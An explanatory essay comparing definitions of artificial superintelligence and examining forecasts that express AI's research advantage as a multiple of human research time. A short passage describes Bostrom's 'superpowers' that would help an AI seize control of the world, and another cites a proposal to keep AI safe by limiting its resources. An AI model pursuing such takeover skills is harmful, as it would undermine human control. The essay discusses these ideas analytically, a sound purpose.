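# Artificial superintelligence: how it is defined, and whether it would be faster human thinking or a different kind of ability

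## What superintelligence means and how its definitions differ

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work about as well as a person. Some authors take that person to be a typical adult, and others an expert. The idea of a machine that outthinks everyone goes back at least to the 1960s. It was once a subject for speculative essays, but AI companies now say they plan to build such a machine, and public campaigns aim to stop them.

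Most definitions share that outline but leave open how a machine would far exceed people. It could do the same thinking in a thousandth of the time, or it could do things that people could not do in any amount of time. A machine a thousand times faster than a mathematician would finish a century of work in about five weeks, but it would not solve problems that mathematicians could never solve. A machine with a different kind of ability might solve those problems too, but nobody could predict when by estimating how long people would need.

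### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

Later authors start from the wording of the statistician Irving John Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good's argument requires a machine that surpasses even the cleverest people because it depends on machine design, which is itself intellectual work. A machine better at this than every engineer could design better machines than people can. The definition doesn't mention speed. A machine could arguably qualify either by producing a great engineer's designs in an afternoon or by producing designs no engineer could have conceived.

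Most later writers take their wording from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined superintelligence more than once. In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), he kept Good's high standard, reserving the word for a general intelligence far superior to "the best human brains" in "every significant cognitive domain". He also distinguished faster processing from "qualitative" advantages, meaning better architectures and learning algorithms, and suggested that the qualitative ones might matter more.

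Bostrom (2014), in a book also called *Superintelligence*, tentatively described a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is the version people now quote, and it is looser than the earlier one because it replaces "the best human brains" with "humans" and "every" with "virtually all". *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human thinking, quotes the definition together with Bostrom's remark that it is noncommittal about how such a mind would be built. The definition also doesn't specify how the mind would come to outperform humans.

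*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the book, criticized that vagueness, calling the definition "provocative but fuzzy". It argued that Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion depends only on domains that help a machine improve its own intelligence, and that a narrower list of tasks would make the risk easier to assess.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book goes on to divide superintelligence into three forms, and here the question of speed comes into the open.

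Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. An emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of the original brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Physical events would seem very slow to it, and a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times the original speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

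A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 such people alive at the same time, though none of them is cleverer than Newton.

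Bostrom defines quality superintelligence as a system that thinks no more slowly than a person does and is "vastly qualitatively smarter". He says its thinking would surpass ours by at least as much as ours surpasses a chimpanzee's.

In *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace compared the forms of superintelligence to ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Grace also noticed that these are not measured in the same unit. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. It is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean.

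*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposed keeping AI systems safe by restricting their memory, clock speed and electricity, but acknowledged that a machine held to human speed in this way could still be superintelligent in the quality of its thinking.

Bostrom compares the forms by their "direct reach", meaning the problems each could solve as it stands. Speed helps most with serial work, where each step must wait for the one before, while numbers help most with parallel work, which a group can divide and do at once. Quality superintelligence could, "in some vague sense", solve problems that neither of the others could solve for practical purposes. Such problems would have many interlocking parts and no way to check a partial solution on its own, and progress on them may require concepts that people cannot find or use well. Bostrom's candidates include some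 art, some strategy, perhaps some scientific breakthroughs, and the old problems of philosophy. He makes the claim about quality tentatively and supports it by analogy, arguing that one genius can write *In Search of Lost Time* but an office building full of hacks probably cannot.

All three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time build the other two and so solve the same problems. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it will eventually build a superintelligence. Any claim about what people "could never do" therefore has to exclude what they could do by first building something smarter and using it to solve the problem.

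### What "qualitative" can mean

A quantitative gain, as opposed to a qualitative change, means doing the same kind of work faster, more cheaply or with more workers. The word "qualitative" covers three different claims, and people often treat evidence for one as if it supported another.

- New methods: the machine uses concepts or methods that people lack.
- Practical reach: the machine solves problems that people could not solve in any feasible time.
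- Absolute reach: the machine solves problems that people could not solve even with unlimited time.

The four-colour theorem shows how practical reach can grow without a change in method. It states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. As Noah Smith recounts in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, mathematicians in the 1970s saw that they could prove it by checking a very large number of cases, and used a computer to do so. A sufficiently patient person could in principle have checked the cases by hand, but the computer made it possible to finish within a career.

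A machine can also find new methods without expanding the range of problems that can be solved. For example, it might prove a well-known theorem in a way no mathematician has thought of.

Absolute reach is the strongest claim, and examples are scarce. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has offered one as a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain, and the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. LeCun argues that if a surgeon reconnected the fibres in a fixed but random order, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well as before. More time would not help, because the obstacle is the wiring. But the same person, with records of the signals, paper and enough patience, could use statistics to work out which fibres belong together and reverse the scrambling. Whether a limit on people is absolute therefore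 depends on whether they may use tools, and how much they could work out with paper and patience is a question for the theory of computation.

Bostrom's account of quality superintelligence draws on all three claims. He describes some problems as out of reach "for all practical purposes", which is a claim about practical reach. He also describes concepts too deep for people to discover, which is a claim about new methods. His chimpanzee example suggests absolute reach, since nobody expects a chimpanzee to work out calculus by thinking for longer.

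This distinction matters for forecasts. If a machine gains only in practical reach, its advantage can still be expressed as a multiple of human research time, such as doing in a year what would take people a thousand. That comparison is unreliable if the machine uses new methods, because it may skip steps that would have taken people a long time. If it gains absolute reach, the comparison is impossible, because people could not do the same work in any amount of time.

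### A measure that leaves time out

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without using people as the yardstick. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action; the environment returns an observation and a reward; the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Chess or a scientific problem fits the same scheme. The score of an agent π is

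$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits counts for about a thousandth as much. The score is in effect an average of expected reward over all these environments, with simpler ones weighted more.

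The score depends mostly on breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores close to zero, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher.

Nobody can compute the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its task requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify which ones. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated the score instead. They drew random programs in a language with eight symbols, used each program as a small environment, discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. The estimate depends on the choice of programming language, and no language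 is uniquely right.

The formula does not measure how fast an agent thinks. It treats an agent as a rule that turns past experience into the next action, with no limit on how long the action takes to choose. Two agents that always choose the same moves get the same score, even if one needs a second for each move and the other a century. Legg and Hutter left speed out deliberately. They considered limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition of intelligence, and pointed out that a rat with human learning ability would not seem more intelligent than a person merely because it had a smaller brain. They did count how much an agent learns from each observation, which is efficiency with data rather than time.

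On this measure, Bostrom's speed superintelligence is no more intelligent than the person it emulates. That seems right as a statement about ability, but it is of little use to anyone who has to compete with such a system. In practice, speed and ability are also less separate than they are in the formula, since a faster machine facing a deadline has time to run a better procedure and so may choose better moves. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score.

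### Better than whom, at what, and by how much

Definitions that compare superintelligence with people differ in which people they use, how many tasks they cover, how large a lead they require, and whether they take time into account.

The most exact about the size of the lead comes from the background papers to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define ASI by comparing two gaps. The machine's lead over the best human professional must be twice that professional's lead over the median one, at every cognitive task. For the related milestone of a superintelligent AI researcher they explain that they measure such gaps in doublings. Suppose the best researcher is worth eight median researchers, which is three doublings. The machine must then stand six doublings above the best researcher, and is worth 64 of them. (The same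 passage also describes the gap as two doublings more, which would make it 32.)

Measuring skill by the value of labour works only if adding researchers can make up for lower individual skill, which is the point in dispute. If 64 of the best researchers could together do what the machine does, its advantage is quantitative. The ratio is meaningless if no number of researchers could do it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also include speed and number of copies in their definition. They describe ASI as roughly an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, extended to every cognitive task. The superhuman AI researcher does the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster, and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. Together, the copies do 900 times the labour of the research staff, all at the level of the best researcher, even if the system is no cleverer than that person.

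Public campaigners use a shorter definition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the signers. More than 71,000 people have now signed. The introduction to the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the demand itself doesn't define superintelligence. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together, and a legislator would have to choose between these meanings. A system that outperforms any single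 scientist at nearly everything might still be less capable than a large laboratory.

Bostrom's book uses a stronger definition when it discusses "superpowers", six skills that would help an AI take control of the world, including strategy, hacking and technology research. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, explains that Bostrom counts such a skill as super only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. This higher standard fits the scenario because an AI trying to seize control would face everyone at once.

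Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a description at the lower end of the range in *The Adolescence of Technology*, without using the word "superintelligence". He describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to prove unsolved theorems. Like Good's definition, this compares AI with one outstanding person, but "most relevant fields" is a much lower standard than Good's "all".

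### Google DeepMind's bar

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), written at Google DeepMind with Legg and Hutter as co-authors, sets out the most fully worked-out standard. It uses AGI for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper compares ASI with groups because a single AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing them with one person would raise questions about what counts as an individual.

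To illustrate this standard, they say an ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It should also do the same tasks perhaps ten or more times faster.

Ten thousand experts working for ten years contribute 100,000 person-years of labour. "Tens of thousands" implies more, and 50,000 experts would contribute 500,000. The paper compares a workforce of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Under the time condition, the machine has to produce better results than all that labour within about a year.

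This standard mixes speed with ability, so knowing that a system had met it would not tell us which of the two was responsible. For example, 50,000 copies of a system exactly as able as a human expert, each running at a hundred times human speed, would do five million person-years of work in a year. If they were as well coordinated as the human group, they would comfortably beat the experts on any problem that yields to more labour, even though no copy ever had a thought beyond an expert's range. A single machine that solved problems the experts never would, but took ten years over each one, would beat them in ability but fail the time condition.

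The time condition is also limited to tasks that the experts can finish. If they would fail at a task, there is no human completion time to divide by ten, so only the requirement to outperform them applies.

The definition specifies 2010 because the human standard changes over time. People with better tools and textbooks can do more, so a machine that surpasses them one year may not surpass them the next. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by fixing the technology and limiting the group of experts and its time. Bostrom faced the same problem and likewise tied the threshold for collective superintelligence to the early twenty-first century. He notes that world population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and that on this basis alone present-day humanity comes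 close to superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

Measuring superintelligence against human performance at a fixed date keeps the definition stable, but human performance can improve after that date. A research field in 2026 has AI tools that it lacked in 2010, and may outperform its 2010 counterpart on some problems. A machine that meets the definition is therefore not necessarily far ahead of the people it works with.

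Genewein and colleagues considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which avoids dates. It would count a system as ASI if the system performed virtually the same alone as together with a large group of people. They rejected it for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people who use AI well might still add something when the AI is far into the superhuman range. It could also be misread as saying that people would have no role, when even a machine that needs no help with its thinking needs people to decide which results are useful and worthwhile. The test does not separate speed from ability either. People could have nothing to contribute because their ideas are worse or because the machine works too fast for them to help.

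| Definition | Better than whom | At how many tasks | By how much | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The cleverest person | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not mentioned |
| Bostrom, general definition | Humans, unspecified | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Not mentioned |
| Bostrom's superpowers, in *Superintelligence 8* | The rest of civilisation combined | Six strategic skills | Substantially | Not mentioned |
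| Legg and Hutter | Nobody; an absolute scale | All computable tasks, simpler ones weighted more | No threshold | Left out on purpose |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | The best professional | Every cognitive task | Twice the best professional's lead over the median | 30 times human speed, in the milestone it extends |
| Future of Life Institute | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | Not mentioned |
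| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better | A tenth of the time or less |

### Uneven abilities, and whether superintelligence is already here

AI systems are far better at some tasks than at others, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes systems that outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but are still "spikey", with serious weaknesses. Definitions of superintelligence differ in whether they allow a system to fall short of humans at some tasks. Good's "all" and Kokotajlo and Lifland's "every" allow no exceptions, while "virtually all" and "essentially all" allow some without specifying how many.

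Systems that excel only in a narrow area have separate names. *AI as IA* applies Bostrom's term "domain-specific" superintelligence to Deep Blue and to AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) instead uses the word "savant", which covers anything from a pocket calculator to a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper's diagram of twenty domains shows a savant surpassing people in two and a superintelligence surpassing them in seventeen, leaving three in which even the superintelligence does not surpass them.

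Two authors have argued that this unevenness makes the usual sequence, first AGI and later ASI, misleading. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, holds that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He defines an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and he argues that people fail this test. Narrow AI systems can estimate what a speaker's face looks like from a voice recording, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and tell a person's age from an image of the retina. Yampolskiy maintains that unaided people could not learn to do these things efficiently. On this argument, a truly general machine would already be a superintelligence, because it could do what no human can and could take on any of Bostrom's three forms.

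Much of that conclusion follows from the definition. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system that is only as good as the median person at most tasks, and Yampolskiy doesn't show how such a system would come to outperform a whole research field. Even if the system could run fast or in many copies, it would need enough hardware to do so.

Yampolskiy proposes to prove that some tasks are beyond people by estimating how quickly an average person can work through the material. The proof would show that 120 years, a generous lifespan, is not enough to learn the task, while a computer needs seconds. This would establish a difference in what people and computers can do in practice, based entirely on speed. The calculation leaves open whether someone who lived for ten thousand years could learn the task.

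A weaker version of this point is hard to dispute. By the time a machine reaches human level at its worst skills, it will be far above human level at its best ones. Genewein and colleagues themselves expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

Smith goes further and argues that superintelligence has already arrived. Computers had superhuman memory and calculating speed decades ago, but lacked language, concepts and the ability to recognise loose patterns. Language models added these at roughly human level, and the combination can go through an entire scientific literature in minutes or be an expert in every field at once, which no person can do. Smith answers the objection that AI is still worse than people at various things by pointing out that human abilities are uneven too. Chimpanzees have better working memory and rabbits have sharper hearing,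 but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence, and people came to dominate the planet without being the best at everything.

This makes power the test of superintelligence instead of breadth. A system that only equals people in judgement and intuition, and is worse than them in other areas, does not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires it to greatly exceed them in virtually all domains. Smith partly accepts this and suggests that AI may never be much better than thoughtful people at judgement and intuition. The superintelligence in the essay is therefore mostly a quantitative gain, combining human-level thinking with enormous speed and memory.

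One example in the essay doesn't fit that description well. A reader trained in number theory wrote to Smith about Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles did most of the work of proving it, but his approach depended on Gerhard Frey's observation that a counterexample to the theorem would produce a very strange elliptic curve, an object from a seemingly distant part of mathematics. The reader argued that such connections are rare, partly because each mathematician knows only a small part of the subject. A system that held all of mathematics in memory might find many more of them. It would differ from people in the quantity of its memory, but that could lead it to a method that people lacked.

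Smith's estimate that AI reasons about as well as a fairly smart human is also out of date, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-produced proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and AI-produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. They still treat ASI as a future stage because their standard covers virtually all tasks, and mathematics is only one domain.

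Companies and politicians use the word more loosely. In the announcement *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, describes AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond it, but does not say how far. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Donald Trump objected to the word "artificial" and announced that the United States government would begin to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Guide, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*). That usage sets no threshold of ability, so it covers all AI, including spam filters.

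## The claim that superintelligence multiplies research time

Forecasters often describe what superintelligence would do for science in years of human work. They estimate how long people would take to reach some result, then how much sooner AI would reach it. On the time-multiplier view, superintelligence itself is measured by how many years of human research it fits into one year. The view is appealing because people can look back at what a century of research produced, but have very little idea what a mind far beyond theirs would produce.

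### A compressed century and a compressed decade

The best-known version of this claim is the "compressed 21st century". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argued that powerful AI could deliver in five to ten years the progress in biology and medicine that human biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100. That is a tenfold speed-up, even though he imagined millions of copies of the system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

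Amodei's case for the factor of ten rests more on talent than on speed. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and they often make them late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that hundreds of such discoveries remain for people clever enough to make the connections.

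He estimated what the compressed century would contain by extending past trends to predict what people could do unaided in the next hundred years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, so he expects another doubling, to about 150. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades, so he expects the end of most cancer. A century at that rate would cut the death rate by about 87%, though he thinks a fall of 95% or more is possible. This method can predict only what people were already on course to achieve.

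Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast for AI research in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Better algorithms were making AI about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over ten years. Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could make the same gain in a year or less. He pictured 100 million AI researchers, each soon working at 100 times human speed, in place of the few hundred people at a leading laboratory.

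He described this as a million times more research effort, but expected it to make research only ten times faster. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and the computing power for those tests would not grow with the workforce. He thought ten was conservative, because some human researchers already make ten times as much progress as others with the same computing power. The tenfold figure describes only the speed of AI research. He expected that research to produce systems "qualitatively smarter" than people, perhaps by as much as an adult is smarter than a child at primary school.

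### MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the claim to technology as a whole. They argue, with supporting calculations, that AI is more likely than not to bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

They start from the slow growth of human research effort, about 4% a year. They define AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to make the same contribution. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers of a given ability grow 25-fold a year.

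At some point AI research effort will equal human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this was likely within two decades and possible much sooner. Once the two are equal, total research effort grows roughly as fast as AI effort does, instead of as fast as the human workforce.

Research progress does not rise in proportion to effort, for two reasons. Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, so each further step takes more work, which economists call "fishing out". Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts ("stepping on toes"). By one estimate the paper uses, a hundred times as much effort in a year speeds up research only about thirtyfold. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double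 every year.

They compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human effort. In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which on their simple model would produce more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

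So far the calculation treats research as pure thought. To allow for laboratory equipment and slow experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. Even the conservative scenario exceeds the resulting 10,000-fold requirement by a factor of a thousand. (Their closing summary describes the conservative growth as ten billion-fold, which does not match their own table, but the argument works with the smaller number.)

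The extra factor of ten is the weakest step. It isn't based on any measurement of how long experiments take, and it assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers with almost unlimited thinking time would choose better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could supply a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. This defends the overall claim but makes it much less informative about any particular problem, since a century's worth of technological progress could occur without producing a treatment for dementia.

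### How the AI 2027 forecast works

Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the time-multiplier view most literally. Their forecast divides the path to ASI into steps between milestones. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which can do the programming in AI research but not necessarily choose the experiments. Next come a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and finally ASI. For each step, they estimated how long people would need without help from AI and with a fixed supply of computing hardware. They then divided that time by a multiplier, which is the number of weeks people would need without AI to match one week of progress with it.

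| Step | People alone | Multiplier during the step | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | Rises from 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | Rises from 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | Rises from 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

These are central estimates, and the first row leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. For example, in the last row, the multiplier is about 700 midway through the step. Dividing 95 years by 700 gives about seven weeks, close to the eight weeks from the full simulation. In total, work that would take humans more than a century takes about a year.

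The estimates of how long humans would take are extremely uncertain. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million years, though they suspect that the upper end is too high. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and published a new model.

The multipliers combine several advantages. To estimate the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined a company whose staff all finish tasks 30 times faster. Each worker would have only a thirtieth as much computing power per task, and informal surveys suggested that this would reduce the gain from 30 to about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because the workers would mostly be copies of one another,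 with the same blind spots. This gave 26, another survey-based method gave 24, and they settled on 25.

The increase from 25 to 250 comes entirely from better judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median. Choosing experiments well and learning more from them accounted for a factor of about 3.25. The superintelligent researcher is defined as two such jumps above the superhuman one, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied by 3.25 twice, which gives about ten. This is weak evidence about a machine better than any of the people in those companies, because it rests on eight acquaintances' guesses about their human colleagues.

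These forecasts predict a far larger increase in labour than in progress, and progress determines when problems are solved. Aschenbrenner gets a tenfold acceleration from a million times the effort, and Kokotajlo and Lifland get a 25-fold acceleration from 900 times the labour. A claim that AI will do "a million years of research in a year" may therefore be true of the hours worked while the field makes only a decade's worth of progress.

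### The formula and its assumptions

All of these forecasts can be reduced to one formula:

$$T_{\text{AI}} = \frac{T_{\text{people}}}{m}$$

Here *T*<sub>people</sub> is the number of years people would need to solve a problem without AI, *m* is the multiplier, and *T*<sub>AI</sub> is the number of years it takes with AI. Using the formula to predict when a problem will be solved requires three assumptions:

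- People would solve the problem eventually.
- One multiplier fits many problems.
- The human route is a fair measure of difficulty, so a problem that takes people twice as long also takes AI about twice as long.

The first assumption is safe for most of Amodei's list, since he built it from things people were already achieving. It is much less safe for the old problems of philosophy, or any problem where people have made no visible progress.

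Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could fit 100 years of biology into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. Both would be speed-ups of at least a hundredfold. He treats them differently because he expects an unavoidable delay from experiments that take a fixed time and must be done in sequence, and that delay would take up much more of a year than of a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect mathematics to speed up more than drug development.

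The history of CRISPR casts doubt on the third. People took 25 years to see that a bacterial defence could be used to edit genes, mostly because it took that long for someone to have the idea. A system that had read all of microbiology and was looking for such tools might have needed an afternoon. But if a problem took people 25 years because they had to follow patients for that long, the same system might need nearly as much time.

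### Whether the view presumes faster human-style thinking

The multiplier expresses the benefit of any better method as time saved, so using it as a measure doesn't assume that AI thinks as people do, only faster. If a machine solves in a year a problem that would have taken people a century, its multiplier is 100, whether it took the same steps a hundred times faster or found a shortcut nobody had thought of.

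The AI 2027 scenario ends with AI research going 2,500 times faster than it would without AI. Second Thoughts' blog post *When Decades Become Days* shows how four improvements could multiply to that number: choosing experiments that teach ten times as much, learning five times more from each one, avoiding the bugs that would have wasted half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. None of these requires the machine to think quickly. The post also points out that the comparison is with future progress without AI, which may be slower than today's because researchers will have used up the easier ideas. The multiplier can therefore rise partly because progress without AI slows down.

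Kokotajlo and Lifland make a related point against the objection that slow tasks cap the speed-up. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot make that half any faster. Doing the other half instantly would only double the speed of research, but AI could raise the overall speed-up above two by choosing much better experiments, so that each one brings more progress.

However, the view comes close to assuming faster human-style thinking when it forecasts the same multiplier for every problem. One would expect a constant multiplier if AI took the same steps as people and did each step, including the experiments, the same number of times faster. The time saved by a new method usually varies from problem to problem, and may be a century for one and nothing for another.

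Three invented problems show the difference. Suppose that one AI system works on all of them.

The first task is to breed a variety of wheat that resists a new fungus. People would need ten years and the AI system would need one, a ratio of 10. The system plans the crosses better but still has to wait for the wheat to grow.

The second is to prove a theorem by connecting two distant branches of mathematics. People would need a hundred years, mostly because hardly anyone knows both branches well enough to see the connection. The AI system is competent in both and finds the proof in just under four days, which is 10,000 times faster.

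The third is a problem that people would not solve however long they worked, but that the AI system solves in a year. There is no number of human years to divide by that one year, so the ratio is undefined.

The system thinks at the same speed on every problem. A forecaster who applied its wheat multiplier to the theorem would expect the proof to take ten years, and would expect the new wheat variety in about nine hours if they applied the theorem multiplier to the wheat. Adding up the first two problems doesn't help either. Together they would take people 110 years and the system about one, and the resulting multiplier of roughly 109 is badly wrong for both.

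### Problems that people would never solve

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the difficulty with the third kind of problem. They write that AI will eventually make discoveries that human civilisation "simply never could have made", that this naively makes the multiplier infinite, and that they are not sure how to handle it. Their scenario has the multiplier reaching 1,000,000 by 2035, which they suggest reading as a mixture of 1,000 in some domains, much more in others, and infinity in the rest. But an ordinary average that includes an infinite value is infinite, so the 1,000,000 can only be a loose way of saying that they expect something enormous, and it cannot be used to estimate when anything will happen.

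They offer chess as an example of a gap that more time would not close, arguing that Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, would never match the top computer engines even if he studied the game for billions of years. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible for a person playing unaided. With paper and unlimited time, Carlsen could carry out an engine's calculations by hand and play its moves. The multiplier for chess is therefore infinite if he plays unaided, and finite but enormous if he can use paper.

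OpenAI met a similar problem when it described AI's progress by how long tasks take people. In November 2025 it reported that AI had gone from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and said it expected AI to handle tasks that take days or weeks soon. It also said it did not know how to think about systems that could do work that would take a person centuries. Researchers can time a programmer on a task that takes an afternoon, but they have to guess how long a person would need for a task that takes centuries, and they may have no way to tell whether a person would ever finish it.

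### The sped-up human as a lower bound

Defenders of the view can accept much of this, because they need not believe that superintelligence would be only a faster human. They can use the sped-up human as a deliberately conservative case. Human ability already exists, and if it would transform science at a thousand times the speed, any improvement in the quality of thought would add to that. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, similarly argues that future systems could be much faster than people even if they "do not wind up being much more intelligent". The 25-fold growth rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use is conservative in the same way, because it includes only additional AI researchers of equal ability, although developers could choose to run fewer, smarter ones.

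*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. The 10,000-fold figure assumes that imitating one firing of a neuron takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. The page presents this as a bound on what physics allows, before any improvement in the quality of thought.

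A system with at least all of people's abilities could solve a problem that consists almost entirely of thinking in at most the time people would take, divided by the system's speed-up. This limit doesn't hold for wheat breeding, because wheat grows no faster when the breeder thinks faster. It also fails if the system lacks even one skill that the problem requires, which is a real possibility because AI abilities are so uneven. And it sets no limit for problems that people would never solve.

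The speed itself is also disputed. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) objected to comparing a computer chip's clock with the firing of neurons. The clock of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second, but the chip does nothing useful in a single tick. A neural network's basic operation is multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes at least about 100 microseconds to do efficiently. A typical language model had to do about 200 of these multiplications one after another to produce each token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, which Erdil described as not too far from human reading speed.

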